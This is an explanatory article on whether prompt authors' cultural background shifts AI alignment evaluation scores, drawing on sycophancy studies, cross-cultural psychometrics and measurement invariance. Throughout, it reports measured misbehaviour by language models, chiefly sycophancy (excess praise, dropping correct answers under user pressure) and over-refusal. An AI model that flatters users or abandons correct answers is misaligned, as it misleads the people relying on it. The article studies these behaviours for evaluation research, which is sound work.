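# Does the cultural background of prompt authors change the results of AI alignment evaluations?

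## How alignment is tested with prompts, and where the author's culture enters

An alignment evaluation tests how an AI model behaves rather than what it can do. The models are mostly large language models (LLMs), programs such as ChatGPT or Claude that read text and write replies. A researcher gives the model a set of written prompts and scores the replies for one kind of conduct, such as helping with dangerous requests, flattering the user, or taking sides in politics. Developers and outside testers use the scores to compare models and decide how far to trust them.

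People write many of these prompts, and they bring their background to the work, including their country, first language, and sense of what is rude, dangerous, or too kind. If that background changes the scores, a model's published results depend partly on who wrote the test.

### From a construct to a score

Researchers use the word *construct* for the trait that a set of prompts should measure, such as honesty or sycophancy (flattering users or giving in to them). Because such traits can't be observed directly, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme from the social sciences for measuring them. The researcher starts with a loose cluster of meanings, narrows it to an explicit definition, builds instruments that fit the definition (prompts, instructions for raters, scoring rules) and applies them. In their example, the trait is text that demeans social groups.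 The researcher picks the groups, chooses patterns that signal demeaning text, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and counts how often each pattern appears in the model's output. Every step discards some possible meanings, and Wallach and colleagues want the definition written down first so that people other than engineers can dispute it.

The weak step in a test is often the definition of what it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are published sets of test items with a scoring rule. About 78 per cent defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and alignment benchmarks often had contested targets such as harmlessness. Contested definitions weaken construct validity, the degree to which a score supports a claim about the trait being measured.

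*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the AI company Anthropic that automates the whole evaluation. A researcher describes a behaviour, and a model spells out what it would look like and generates scenarios likely to bring it out. A model then plays the user in conversations with the model under test. Finally, an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, rates each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. The researcher can average the scores or report the elicitation rate, which is the share of scores that are 7 or higher. On 40 conversations that the team had also scored by hand, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

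Other evaluations use cruder scores. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives an unsafe answer, so a lower rate is better. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Either number alone can mislead, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero but be useless. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that pass-or-fail shares like these were the main or only metric in 166 of 210 safety benchmarks, and that only 36 of the 210 distinguished between levels of harm.

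Benchmarks can also use the same name for scores they calculate differently. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 benchmarks and found that one attack success rate may count every successful attack, another may count only distinct attack strategies, and a third may grade severity. A difference between an Indian team's published score and an American team's could therefore come from the judges and counting rules as well as from the prompt authors.

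### Two prompts about flattery

Sycophancy shows how much room a single construct leaves. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) starts from dictionary definitions and earlier research and arrives at nine preliminary facets, among them uncritical evaluation, deference to authority and obsequiousness. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) narrows the term to two behaviours, agreeing with a false claim and praising the user. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, take praise alone. They score the praise in a reply, estimate how much the situation warrants, and count only the surplus:

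excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

Vennemeyer and colleagues use a formula in which warranted praise rises with the quality of the user's work relative to what one would expect of that user. Praising a child for adding 5 and 5 is fine, for example, but praising a mathematics professor for the same sum is flattery. By this measure, 15.1 per cent of replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 12.0 per cent of those from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained too much praise. The researchers leave the formula's parameters adjustable because norms of praise differ between cultures.

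Suppose two people are given the same instruction to write a message in which a user shows the model some middling work and asks for an opinion, so that the evaluator can see whether the model overpraises it. (Both people and both prompts are invented.) An author in Ohio writes in English as a woman applying for a sales job. She pastes in her cover letter, says she is really proud of it, and asks what the model thinks. An author in Seoul writes in Korean as a junior employee with a draft email to his department head. The draft opens with a remark about the autumn weather. The employee apologises that it is clumsy and asks the model to look it over. The model calls the cover letter fantastic and tells the employee that his respect for his superior shines through. A judge gives the first reply 8 out of 10 for flattery and the second 4. The authors' backgrounds could have produced that gap in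 five ways.

An author's culture can enter through the choice of what to test. The Ohio prompt is about praise for talent and the Seoul prompt is about praise for good manners, and each author may think their case is the obvious example of flattery. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) notes that Korean emails to superiors often begin with seasonal greetings, and that English-centred benchmarks rarely reflect this practice. Across a whole benchmark, the choice of what to test determines which harms can be detected. The Indonesian benchmark IndoSafety has seven local categories, including regional separatism and supernatural beliefs. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) could not find these categories in two widely used Western lists of harms.

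An author's culture can also enter through a prompt's wording. Users can ask indirectly for a compliment by saying they are proud, or for reassurance by apologising. Oh and colleagues cite research in which users from different cultures vary in how directly they make requests, and other research in which small changes in phrasing alter what models do.

The language of a prompt can also matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the model. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports how often models dropped a correct answer under pressure from the user. On one set of questions, Qwen, a Chinese model, did so in 64 per cent of cases in English and 10 per cent in Japanese. Llama did so often in every language, and GPT seldom did in any.

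The setting of a prompt is the country, institutions, people and customs that it mentions or implies. The settings here are an American job market and a Korean office hierarchy. Authors tend to choose settings they know, although an author in Seoul could set a prompt in Ohio.

Rating is the last step. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) asked 60 people, five in each of 12 countries, to label whether an AI in 31 short texts was showing a behaviour such as stereotyping or reinforcing a delusion. The labels covered 11 questions of interpretation. The majorities in all 12 countries agreed on only one question, and majorities in different countries chose opposing labels on four. A model had adapted the texts to each country, so some of that disagreement may come from the texts rather than the raters. Raters from the same country can also disagree. When Vennemeyer and colleagues had two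 American schoolteachers mark excessive praise, the two agreed at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) heard about the same difficulty when they interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*.

Rating is a less direct route than the others for the prompt author's culture to influence results, because someone else may score the responses. The author's background affects the ratings only when the author also supplies the scoring rule or the reference answer, which may well happen in a small team.

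### Three questions that look like one

Discussions of culture and AI testing tend to run three questions together, and evidence for one often does duty for another.

Sattigeri (2026), in *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, tested whether a prompt's cultural setting changes a model's behaviour, using forced choices between a principled answer and one that merely agrees with the user. The test used 50 English items, a literal Hindi translation of them, and 50 Hindi items adapted to Indian life. On the one model that took all three sets, translation raised the rate of sycophantic choices by 2 percentage points and adaptation raised it by a further 14. The confidence interval on the larger figure runs from 4 to 26, so the direction is clear enough but the size is uncertain. The study doesn't show whether the author's background matters, because Claude Opus drafted the Hindi items, two annotators edited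 them, and no second group from another country wrote a comparison set.

Researchers can check whether authors from different cultures write different prompts by reading the prompts, without running a model on them. Gupta and colleagues made a similar comparison, but with AI models as the authors. When they had different models write political test questions, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 produced more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model.

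Do prompts by authors from different cultures yield different scores for the same construct? Only this question asks about the author effect, which is the change in a model's score caused by who wrote the prompts when the construct and the instructions to authors stay fixed. Answering yes to either of the other questions does not establish an author effect. The authors in Ohio and Seoul might write different prompts and find the model equally fawning in both. A setting that shifts the model's behaviour contributes to the author effect only if the authors themselves choose different settings, not if the experimenter dictates them.

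In the work on Bloom, the closest result to an author effect again comes from prompts written by models. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 devise scenarios once, then had four different models write the user's side of the conversation. The test was meant to distinguish ordinary models from ones with a planted quirk. For a quirk labelled "increasing pep", the scores of the two kinds of model differed by about 6 points with most of the writers, but by only 1 point when GPT-5 was the writer. So the writer can change a score even when the scenarios and the judge stay the same. This result is no guide to the size of a cultural effect among people. A gap between human authors would also need checking, because two sets of prompts can differ in score simply by measuring slightly different traits (the problem of measurement invariance).

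### Country as a stand-in for culture

Most of this work defines "culture" as a country or a native language because researchers can easily record these. Ayad and colleagues treat 12 countries as 12 cultures and test all of them in English. The Arabic benchmark AraSafe has prompts from 110 native speakers in eight countries, but Mustafa and Wu point out that roughly two thirds of the contributors come from Egypt, so "Arabic" in this benchmark mostly means Egyptian.

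Country and language do not correspond to each other, let alone to culture. Mustafa and Wu cite a test of WildGuard, a filter for harmful text, in Singapore. It scored 78.89 out of 100 on an accuracy measure for Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2.32 for Tamil, although the same population uses both on the same platform. A study that listed its prompt writers only as Singaporean would not reveal that difference.

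Views also vary widely within a country. On gun control, for example, Oh and colleagues note that appeals to individual liberty sound distinctively American, yet many Americans put public safety first. Five raters per country cannot represent that range of views. Ayad and colleagues found that their LLM judges matched the human majority best in countries where the humans agreed with each other, such as Nigeria. Some of a model's apparent errors about a culture may therefore reflect disagreement within that culture.

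A study that records only nationality or native language leaves out region, religion, class and generation. It also leaves out the history of people who grew up in one country and work in another, which is a problem here because university laboratories employ many of them.

### Who writes safety prompts now

The most direct count of who writes the tests comes from *SafetyPrompts*, in which Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024. People wrote the entries by hand in 70 of them, mostly the researchers who wrote the accompanying papers. Of the 20 organisations with the most datasets, 16 are American; the exceptions are Bocconi, Oxford, Tsinghua and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Language models generated all the prompts in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. For those 21, the relevant background is what the model absorbed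 in training rather than a person's culture.

The languages are similarly skewed. English was the only language in 113 of Röttger and colleagues' 144 datasets, and in 165 of the 195 benchmarks in Solanke's more recent catalogue. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from computational-linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024, and excluded the 28 per cent that were not about LLM safety. In the rest, English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

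Going beyond English does not necessarily bring in new authors. Mustafa and Wu, writing in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety and nearly all of them multilingual or non-English. Only 8 of the 37 consist entirely of material by native speakers. Two are translations from English throughout, 2 are wholly synthetic, and 25 mix the methods. (The sorting is rough. When a second rater rescored 12 of the benchmarks for how native their data were, agreement was a weak 0.21, and the two then had to sharpen their definitions.)

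MultiJail is a set of 315 English prompts translated into nine other languages. Direct translation changes the language but keeps the original author's choice of topic and setting. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) acknowledges that its 33 categories of opinion, because they are translated, miss forms of sycophancy that depend on a region's own controversies.

These reviews contain no data on where the prompt writers grew up. Röttger and colleagues counted affiliations, Yong and colleagues counted languages studied, and Mustafa and Wu looked at how each benchmark got its data. Affiliation doesn't show upbringing, since someone who works at Stanford could have grown up anywhere. It is well established that the pool of authors is narrow by institution and by language. The pool is probably narrow by culture too, but we can only guess how narrow.

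### Whether every choice is a cultural one

Oh and colleagues argue that any decision in an evaluation, even a technical one, can carry cultural assumptions. Developers pick tasks that matter where they live, but rating the sentiment of beer reviews is of little use in a country that bans alcohol. Standards for a good answer also differ, and annotators in five English-speaking countries disagreed about what counts as hate speech. On rating scales, Chinese and Japanese raters lean towards the midpoint, while Americans readily give high marks. Using an LLM as the judge adds another set of cultural assumptions. Even in MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for models that is treated as neutral, 28 per cent of the questions require culturally sensitive knowledge.

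One reply is that the same figure leaves 72 per cent. Some constructs also rest on facts rather than norms. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* counts agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim is false and the model gives the right answer when asked neutrally, so nobody has to decide how much warmth is too much. Sattigeri's results point the same way, though they rest on only 15 to 20 items per category. On requests for advice, two models were 20 and 25 points more sycophantic with the adapted Hindi prompts than with the English ones. On factual questions, one of those two, Mistral, had the same rate in both languages. Mustafa and Wu, who want harm categories with local roots, say that people express harm in different ways but that their findings do "not imply that harm itself is culturally relative".

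The reply works better for definitions than for scores. Whether a model abandons a correct answer is about as culture-free a construct as sycophancy research has, yet Qwen's rate of doing so differed by more than 50 points between English and Japanese. A factual definition protects the choice of construct and the rating from the author's culture, but the wording, language and setting can still be affected. Oh and colleagues' claim is hard to dispute as a claim about what *can* happen, but their paper is a position paper, and only measurement can show how far any one of these choices moves a score.

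## When prompts from two cultures measure the same thing

If a model scored 20 points higher for flattery on prompts from Ohio than on prompts from Seoul, the gap would show a difference in flattery only if both sets measured flattery. Psychologists faced this problem decades ago, when they began giving personality and intelligence tests from one country to people in another.

### Construct, method and item bias

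Test scores are biased when differences in them don't correspond to differences in the trait being measured. Van de Vijver and Tanzer (1997), in *Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment*, give the example of the question "What is the capital of Poland?" It is a fair way to compare how many pupils in each country know that fact, but as a measure of general geographical knowledge it favours pupils who live near Poland. A test may be biased between Germans and Japanese but not between Germans and Danes, so it can be called unbiased only for particular comparisons.

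Construct bias arises when the trait itself differs between cultures. Van de Vijver and Tanzer give the example of filial piety, or being a good son or daughter. A Western questionnaire on it would leave out much of what matters in China, such as readiness to support one's elderly parents financially. They also describe a "lie scale", a set of questions meant to detect people who exaggerate their virtue. Singaporean adolescents scored far higher on it than British ones. One item was about dropping litter, which Singapore punishes with heavy fines, so many of the Singaporeans who denied littering may have been telling the truth. Prompts that test for flattery run the same risk if one author sees deference to a boss as ordinary politeness and another sees it as fawning.

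Method bias comes from how the test is given. Scottish children did better than Zambian children at sorting photographs of animals and vehicles, but the two groups did equally well with miniature models of the same things. In another study, Hispanic respondents chose the ends of a five-point scale more often than white Americans did, and the difference disappeared on a ten-point scale. Prompt authors could introduce method bias if those in one country tended to write long, polite conversations and those in another wrote single blunt questions. Such a habit would shift the results of all of an author's prompts in the same direction.

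Item bias, also called differential item functioning (DIF), affects single questions. An item shows DIF if people from two groups who have the same level of the trait have different chances of agreeing with the item or solving it. He and van de Vijver (2012), in *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research*, cite the statement "I never make a long trip without checking the safety of my car", which does not apply to most students in developing countries. To find such items, psychologists usually compare members of the two groups who have the same total score.

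### Translating a test, adapting it or writing a new one

The easiest way to use a test in another culture is to translate it closely, which He and van de Vijver call adoption. The usual check is back-translation, in which a second translator puts the text back into the original language without seeing the original, and the researcher compares the two versions. This catches many errors but not all. Van de Vijver and Tanzer repeat an example from the psychologist Ronald Hambleton, in which the English question was where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live. The Swedish translation used the phrase "swimming feet", which gives a strong clue to the answer. Back-translation would probably have missed this, since a translator could easily turn the Swedish phrase back into "webbed feet". A committee that includes experts on the language, the culture and testing has a better chance of noticing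 such a problem.

The International Test Commission, which sets standards for psychological testing, has guidelines for adapting tests to other cultures. Van de Vijver and Hambleton (1996) presented them in *Translating Tests* and warned that producing a sound test for another culture almost always takes more work than translating it literally.

One alternative to close translation is adaptation, which means translating the items that carry over and rewriting or replacing the rest. The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a questionnaire about anxiety, has adapted versions in more than 40 languages. The other alternative is assembly, which means writing a new test locally. Researchers can compare scores directly on a closely translated test if it is free of bias, but the test may fit the new culture badly. A new test fits best, but He and van de Vijver hold that it rules out any numerical comparison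 across cultures. With an adapted test, researchers can compare the shared items or use statistical methods that tolerate some differences between versions.

This rule complicates the study of prompt authors. If an author in Ohio and an author in Seoul each write prompts from the same definition of flattery, they create two new tests, and strictly speaking, nobody may subtract one score from the other. Nobody can conclude from the gap that the model flatters Americans more than Koreans. But a developer can still observe that its published score would have been different with a different author, which is all that "author effect" means. The developer can't tell from the gap alone whether the model behaved differently or the authors tested different things.

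He and van de Vijver describe the convergence approach, in which researchers in each culture write their own test and participants from every culture take all the tests. A related study in South Africa gave children two versions of a cognitive test, one with content from Afrikaans culture and one with content from Tswana culture. Each group did better on the version made for them. The convergence approach is cumbersome with people because they have to take so many tests, but researchers can give a language model as many as they like.

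### A personality test built in China

Local psychologists wrote the Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory, and some of its scales had no counterpart in imported tests, among them harmony, face and *ren qing*, the exchange of favours according to unspoken rules. *Indigenous Chinese Personality Constructs* (Cheung, Leung and colleagues, 2001) describes the inventory. Psychologists in Hong Kong and mainland China collected descriptions of people from contemporary novels, proverbs, earlier research and informal street surveys. They turned these into yes-or-no statements, tested them and discarded the weak ones. The final version had 510 items, and the psychologists based its norms on the answers of 2,444 people.

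Cheung and colleagues gave 279 students in Beijing and Guangzhou the personality part of the inventory and a Chinese translation of a leading Western questionnaire, which measures the "Big Five" traits: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. They then ran a factor analysis, which groups scales whose scores rise and fall together. Four of the six resulting groups mixed scales from both tests. The fifth, which they named Interpersonal Relatedness, contained only Chinese scales, and the sixth, Openness, only Western ones.

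The translated Western test had worked reasonably well in China, where an earlier analysis of the same students' answers had recovered all five of its traits. That analysis could not reveal a missing dimension, because factor analysis can only group the questions on the test. Likewise, a translated safety benchmark cannot reveal problems that its prompts don't cover.

The local authors found content that the foreign test lacked, but whether that content is a separate trait depends on which other questions are in the analysis. *Mapping Chinese personality* (Yik and colleagues, 2023) reports a later analysis of a revised inventory and a shorter Big Five test, with data from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. It found five factors instead of six, and Interpersonal Relatedness shared one of them with items on dependability and conscientiousness. The Chinese team also wrote its own Openness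 scales, but when Cheung, Cheung and colleagues (2008) gave them to 1,911 adults for *Relevance of openness as a personality dimension in Chinese culture*, the scales merged with the inventory's existing factors. The relational traits also aren't unique to China, since the 2001 study found that a six-factor model fitted Hawaiian students better than a five-factor one.

### What each level of invariance allows one to compare

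Measurement invariance means that a test relates to its trait in the same way in every group. Researchers usually check for it with a simple model of each item:

item score = intercept + loading × trait + error

An item's loading is how strongly its score rises with the trait. Its intercept is the expected score for someone with an average level of the trait, as *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains for a depression questionnaire (the "alignment" in the title is a statistical procedure). Researchers then test whether loadings and intercepts are equal across groups, one level at a time. The summary below draws on that paper, on He and van de Vijver, and on *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, which applies the method to a European survey of values.

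| Level | What is equal across groups | What one may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items measure the same trait | The structure of the test, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Differences and relationships found within each group |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores between groups |

Van de Vijver and Tanzer explain the gap between metric and scalar invariance with temperature. A rise of 10 degrees is the same on the Celsius and Kelvin scales, but a reading of 20 is not, because the scales start from different zeros. (He and van de Vijver use kilometres and miles for the same purpose, which is a worse fit: those share a zero and differ in the size of the unit.)

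If prompts by two groups of authors had metric invariance, a developer could say that a new training method reduced flattery equally on both sets. The developer would need scalar invariance to say that the model flatters more on one set than on the other. Most headlines about culture and AI would also require scalar invariance.

### How one prompt can move a score

The item model above suits ratings on a scale. For outcomes with two values, such as flattered or didn't flatter, psychologists use item response theory. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives the probability of the outcome as

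P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In an ability test, θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. In a test of flattery, θ can stand for the model's tendency to flatter and b for how strongly a prompt discourages it. If θ equals b, the chance of flattery is 50 per cent.

In an invented example, a model with θ = 0 answers five prompts, each in two versions. Four prompts work identically in both versions. The wording of prompt 3 in version B happens to invite a compliment, so its b falls from 0 to −2.

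| Prompt | b in version A | Chance of flattery | b in version B | Chance of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 73% | −1 | 73% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 62% | −0.5 | 62% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | −2 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 38% | 0.5 | 38% |
| 5 | 1 | 27% | 1 | 27% |
| Average | | 50% | | 58% |

The score rises by nearly 8 points although the model's tendency hasn't changed. An evaluator who assumed the two versions were equivalent would infer that θ had risen from 0 to about 0.34. If enough models take both versions, the error is easy to find because prompt 3 stands out from the other four.

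A shift in all five prompts is much harder to detect. The formula contains only the difference θ − b, so lowering every b by 0.34 has the same effect as raising θ by 0.34. No amount of data on these prompts could separate the two explanations. Method bias often shifts every item in this way, so van de Vijver and Tanzer warn that screening for biased items doesn't protect against it. The solution is to find anchors, which are items we have reason to believe did not change, and to measure the others against them.

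### Translated tests taken by a hundred models

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied these methods to language models in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They knew of no earlier systematic attempt. They gave 102 models a set of 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models a 400-question general-knowledge test in 7 languages. The models were all openly available and had fewer than 20 billion parameters, which makes them small by current standards. The researchers marked nearly 569,000 answers right or wrong and fitted three models to each language separately, with the knowledge test also divided into six subject areas. One was the Rasch model. The others were

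P = σ(a(θ − b)) and P = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

Here a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and c is the chance that a very weak model gets the item right, for instance by guessing.

Dhar and colleagues tested whether translated problems rank the same way in each language, for example whether the hardest in English are also the hardest in Thai. They used Kendall's W, which equals 1 when all the rankings are identical. On the mathematics test, W was 0.544 for difficulty, 0.408 for guessing and 0.185 for discrimination. Eleven random rankings would average about 0.09. Noise alone doesn't explain the low agreement on discrimination. When they split the models into two random halves, the halves agreed fairly well on discrimination within a language, with an average correlation of 0.61, but the average between languages was about 0.10.

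European languages agreed with each other more than with the rest, which raised the overall agreement slightly. Dhar and colleagues concluded that it did not, because W for difficulty rose slightly, to 0.560, when they removed the Indo-European languages. But W tends to be higher when there are fewer rankings, even random ones. The average correlation between pairs of languages, which can be calculated from W, fell from 0.50 to 0.45 on the mathematics test and from 0.52 to 0.41 on the knowledge test, so most of the agreement remained without them.

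The researchers then looked for the individual items that had shifted. They put English and each other language on a common scale, using as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages, and tested the remaining items one by one. On average, 48.3 per cent of the tested mathematics items and 31.8 per cent of the knowledge items were significantly harder or easier than in English. The average shifts were large, at 1.14 and 1.50 units of b, compared with 2 for prompt 3 in the invented example. Across the mathematics and knowledge items, translation changed the probability of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for an average item, and by about 38 for the items with significant shifts.

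The rate also varied by language, from 21 per cent of knowledge items in Spanish to 69 per cent in Swahili. Dhar and colleagues still attribute the problem to particular items, because the anchors had already accounted for each language's overall difficulty. That is reasonable if the anchors were stable. If translation into Swahili made every question harder by the same amount, this method would count the added difficulty as a weakness of the models in Swahili.

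These differences can also appear in factual and technical questions. Science and technology had the highest share of shifted items, at 45.1 per cent, and the humanities had the lowest, at 23.5 per cent. However, difficulty rankings agreed better in science and medicine than in other subjects, and Dhar and colleagues suggest that translation affects reasoning questions less than culturally situated ones.

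Dhar and colleagues recommend retranslating or removing the items that shift. But researchers may have to remove many items. Van de Vijver and Tanzer describe a comparison of American and Nigerian students on a supposedly "culture fair" intelligence test, in which researchers had to drop 24 of the 46 items because they were biased or didn't fit the statistical model. The remaining items may be comparable but cover much less of the trait.

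This is at most indirect evidence about alignment prompts. Both tests are translations from English, and every question has a right answer, unlike a request for feedback on a cover letter, where the score depends on a judge. Each Thai problem in the study also has an English version, so one can check whether that problem became harder. Prompts that two authors write independently have no matching versions and no natural anchors, and the only link between the two sets is that the same models answer both.

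### Whether models can stand in for test-takers

All of these methods were made for people, so one could object that they don't carry over to models. In a human study, different groups of people take the same test, whereas Dhar and colleagues gave the same models different versions of a test and treated the versions as the groups. They acknowledge that the classical procedure doesn't suit this design well. It compares groups at equal levels of ability, and a model's ability may itself depend on the language.

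Giving both sets of prompts to the same test-taker is mostly an advantage, though, for finding out whether the prompt authors' culture affects the results. A difference in scores can't come from a difference between two populations, which is the hardest explanation to rule out with humans. He and van de Vijver recommend giving both versions of a test to bilingual people where possible. A model that answers two sets of English prompts is even better controlled, because its training and the language are the same both times.

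The more damaging objection is that θ, the stable trait that the methods assume lies behind the answers, may not exist. Human questionnaires have given poor evidence of such a trait in models. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave 21 psychological scales to six models. Only about 70 per cent of the answers to the original questions were valid, partly because models replied that an AI doesn't attend parties or that both options were equally good. Scores also changed with the language, differing from the English ones by between 5 and 20.2 per cent in 43 of 112 subcategories. The largest gap was in Arabic, on a scale about how far self-worth depends on God's love. The models may have expressed a different attitude in Arabic, or the translated items may have been easier to agree with, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

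In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested whether the problem was using questions made for humans. He wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing too much or adding unwanted disclaimers, and had each of 25 models answer every item 30 times. The answers fell into five consistent traits, which reappeared when he split the data in half. But a test can be internally consistent and still reveal almost nothing about behavior. When 151 people rated the models' responses to ordinary requests, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.09 with the models' descriptions of themselves. For guardedness, the trait closest to refusal, the correlation was −0.14.

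These failures count heavily against asking a model what it is like, but less against alignment evaluations, which mostly score what a model does. In the same study, people and LLM judges rated the models' behaviour separately and agreed at 0.51 on average, so the behaviour they observed was reasonably stable. Contreras's comparison of item formats is more worrying for prompt authors. He wrote some items as plain statements and others as short scenarios with four options, both aimed at the same tendencies. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. If changing the format can do that when one person writes all the items, a shared definition doesn't guarantee that two authors' prompts measure the same trait. Researchers can at least test this by checking whether both sets of prompts rank the models in a similar order.

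That check needs many models, and they aren't independent as survey respondents are. Models from one company share data and training methods, and 30 runs of one model don't count as 30 models. Contreras gave each model the same total weight however often it ran, and repeated his analysis leaving out one developer at a time. Four of the five traits held up. When he left out OpenAI's four models, the fifth trait, verbosity, had a similarity of only 0.61 to the version found with all the models, where 0.95 or more counts as equivalent.

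## How much scores move with wording, prompt language and a named country

The authors in Ohio and Seoul wrote different prompts, but a single author would also write different prompts on different days. Models react to small changes in wording and layout that have nothing to do with culture. A gap in scores between the two countries' prompts therefore means little until we know how much scores change when one person rewords a prompt without changing its meaning.

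Most of the evidence comes from value surveys, in which researchers ask models questions from human opinion polls. These surveys are easy to run in many languages, and the polls provide human answers for comparison. But they are only a rough guide to alignment evaluations, which test for behavior such as refusal or flattery rather than opinions on issues such as abortion.

### Rewording, reordering and reformatting

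Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested four families of models on three sets of factual questions and three sets of opinion questions, all multiple-choice. They changed the prompts in seven ways and calculated, for each question and each kind of change,

consistency = times the model gave its most common answer / number of versions

They set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that any change in the answer came from the prompt.

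| Change to the prompt | Consistency, factual questions | Consistency, opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for some words | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Small spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Reworded instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| New labels for the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| New layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| New order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |

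When Kamal and colleagues reworded the instruction for an opinion question, about one answer in nine differed from the model's usual one. Reordering the options seems far more disruptive, but the consistency figure for opinion questions may be too low. A model that chooses the same option after a shuffle has to give a different letter if that option has moved, and they mention tracking options through the shuffle only for questions with a correct answer.

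*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) reports that three paraphrases left most results unchanged, but all six models chose substantially different options when the order changed.

The effect of wording also depends on the type of task. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), which used five wordings of each task, answers to a values questionnaire varied by 9.3 per cent and decisions in concrete scenarios by only 2.5 per cent. That is encouraging for alignment evaluations, which mostly use scenarios. But in all three studies the researchers made light edits meant to preserve the meaning. A second author writing from scratch will change much more, so the noise between authors is probably larger than these figures.

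### A cultural bias that depended on the answer scale

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked whether this kind of noise could hide the cultural differences that researchers look for. They tested three assumptions behind the many studies that place a model's values near those of some country: that the result is stable under trivial changes to the test, that a model's agreement with a country on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can steer a model to a country's views. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Newer models may give more consistent results.

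One test of stability used 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Models received the options in ascending or descending order and had to answer with either an option's number or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human results had a standard deviation of 0.114 between countries. Changing the format often shifted the models' answers by more than that.

In another test, GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated which version they preferred. Requiring the models to give a reason before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on preferences between long-term and short-term thinking, but only 0.015 on preferences about hierarchy. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the noise measured on one topic is the same on another.

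Khan and colleagues tested extrapolation using six cultural dimensions devised by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism and avoidance of uncertainty. They had the models answer for 65 countries and grouped the countries by similarity on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using only some. With one or two dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance. Data from people gave the same result, so the problem lies at least partly in Hofstede's dimensions rather than the models.

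Steering meant telling the models to answer as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Prompts tuned by an optimisation program reduced the ratio to 1.94. Part of the distance between models and people probably comes from the comparison itself, because a country's answer is an average over many people and a model has to pick one of four options.

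Khan and colleagues then showed that forcing a model to choose can give a misleading picture of its preferences. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between lives in different countries and reported that it valued some above others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two people from different countries it would rather save, covering every pair of 11 countries in both orders. The model favoured some countries when it answered on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but it chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that offered it.

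GPT-4o may have learned to choose the neutral option whenever there is one and still favour some people when there isn't, so its neutral answers don't prove that it is impartial. But two authors with the same instructions could easily differ over whether to offer a neutral option, and here that choice determined whether the model looked biased.

### Prompt language compared with a named country

Early studies added culture to prompts either by translating them or by telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that naming a country in English prompts reproduced meaningful cultural differences, but adds that the results may depend on the language and phrasing. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) reports that models were fairly consistent within one language but could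 answer the same question differently in Chinese and English.

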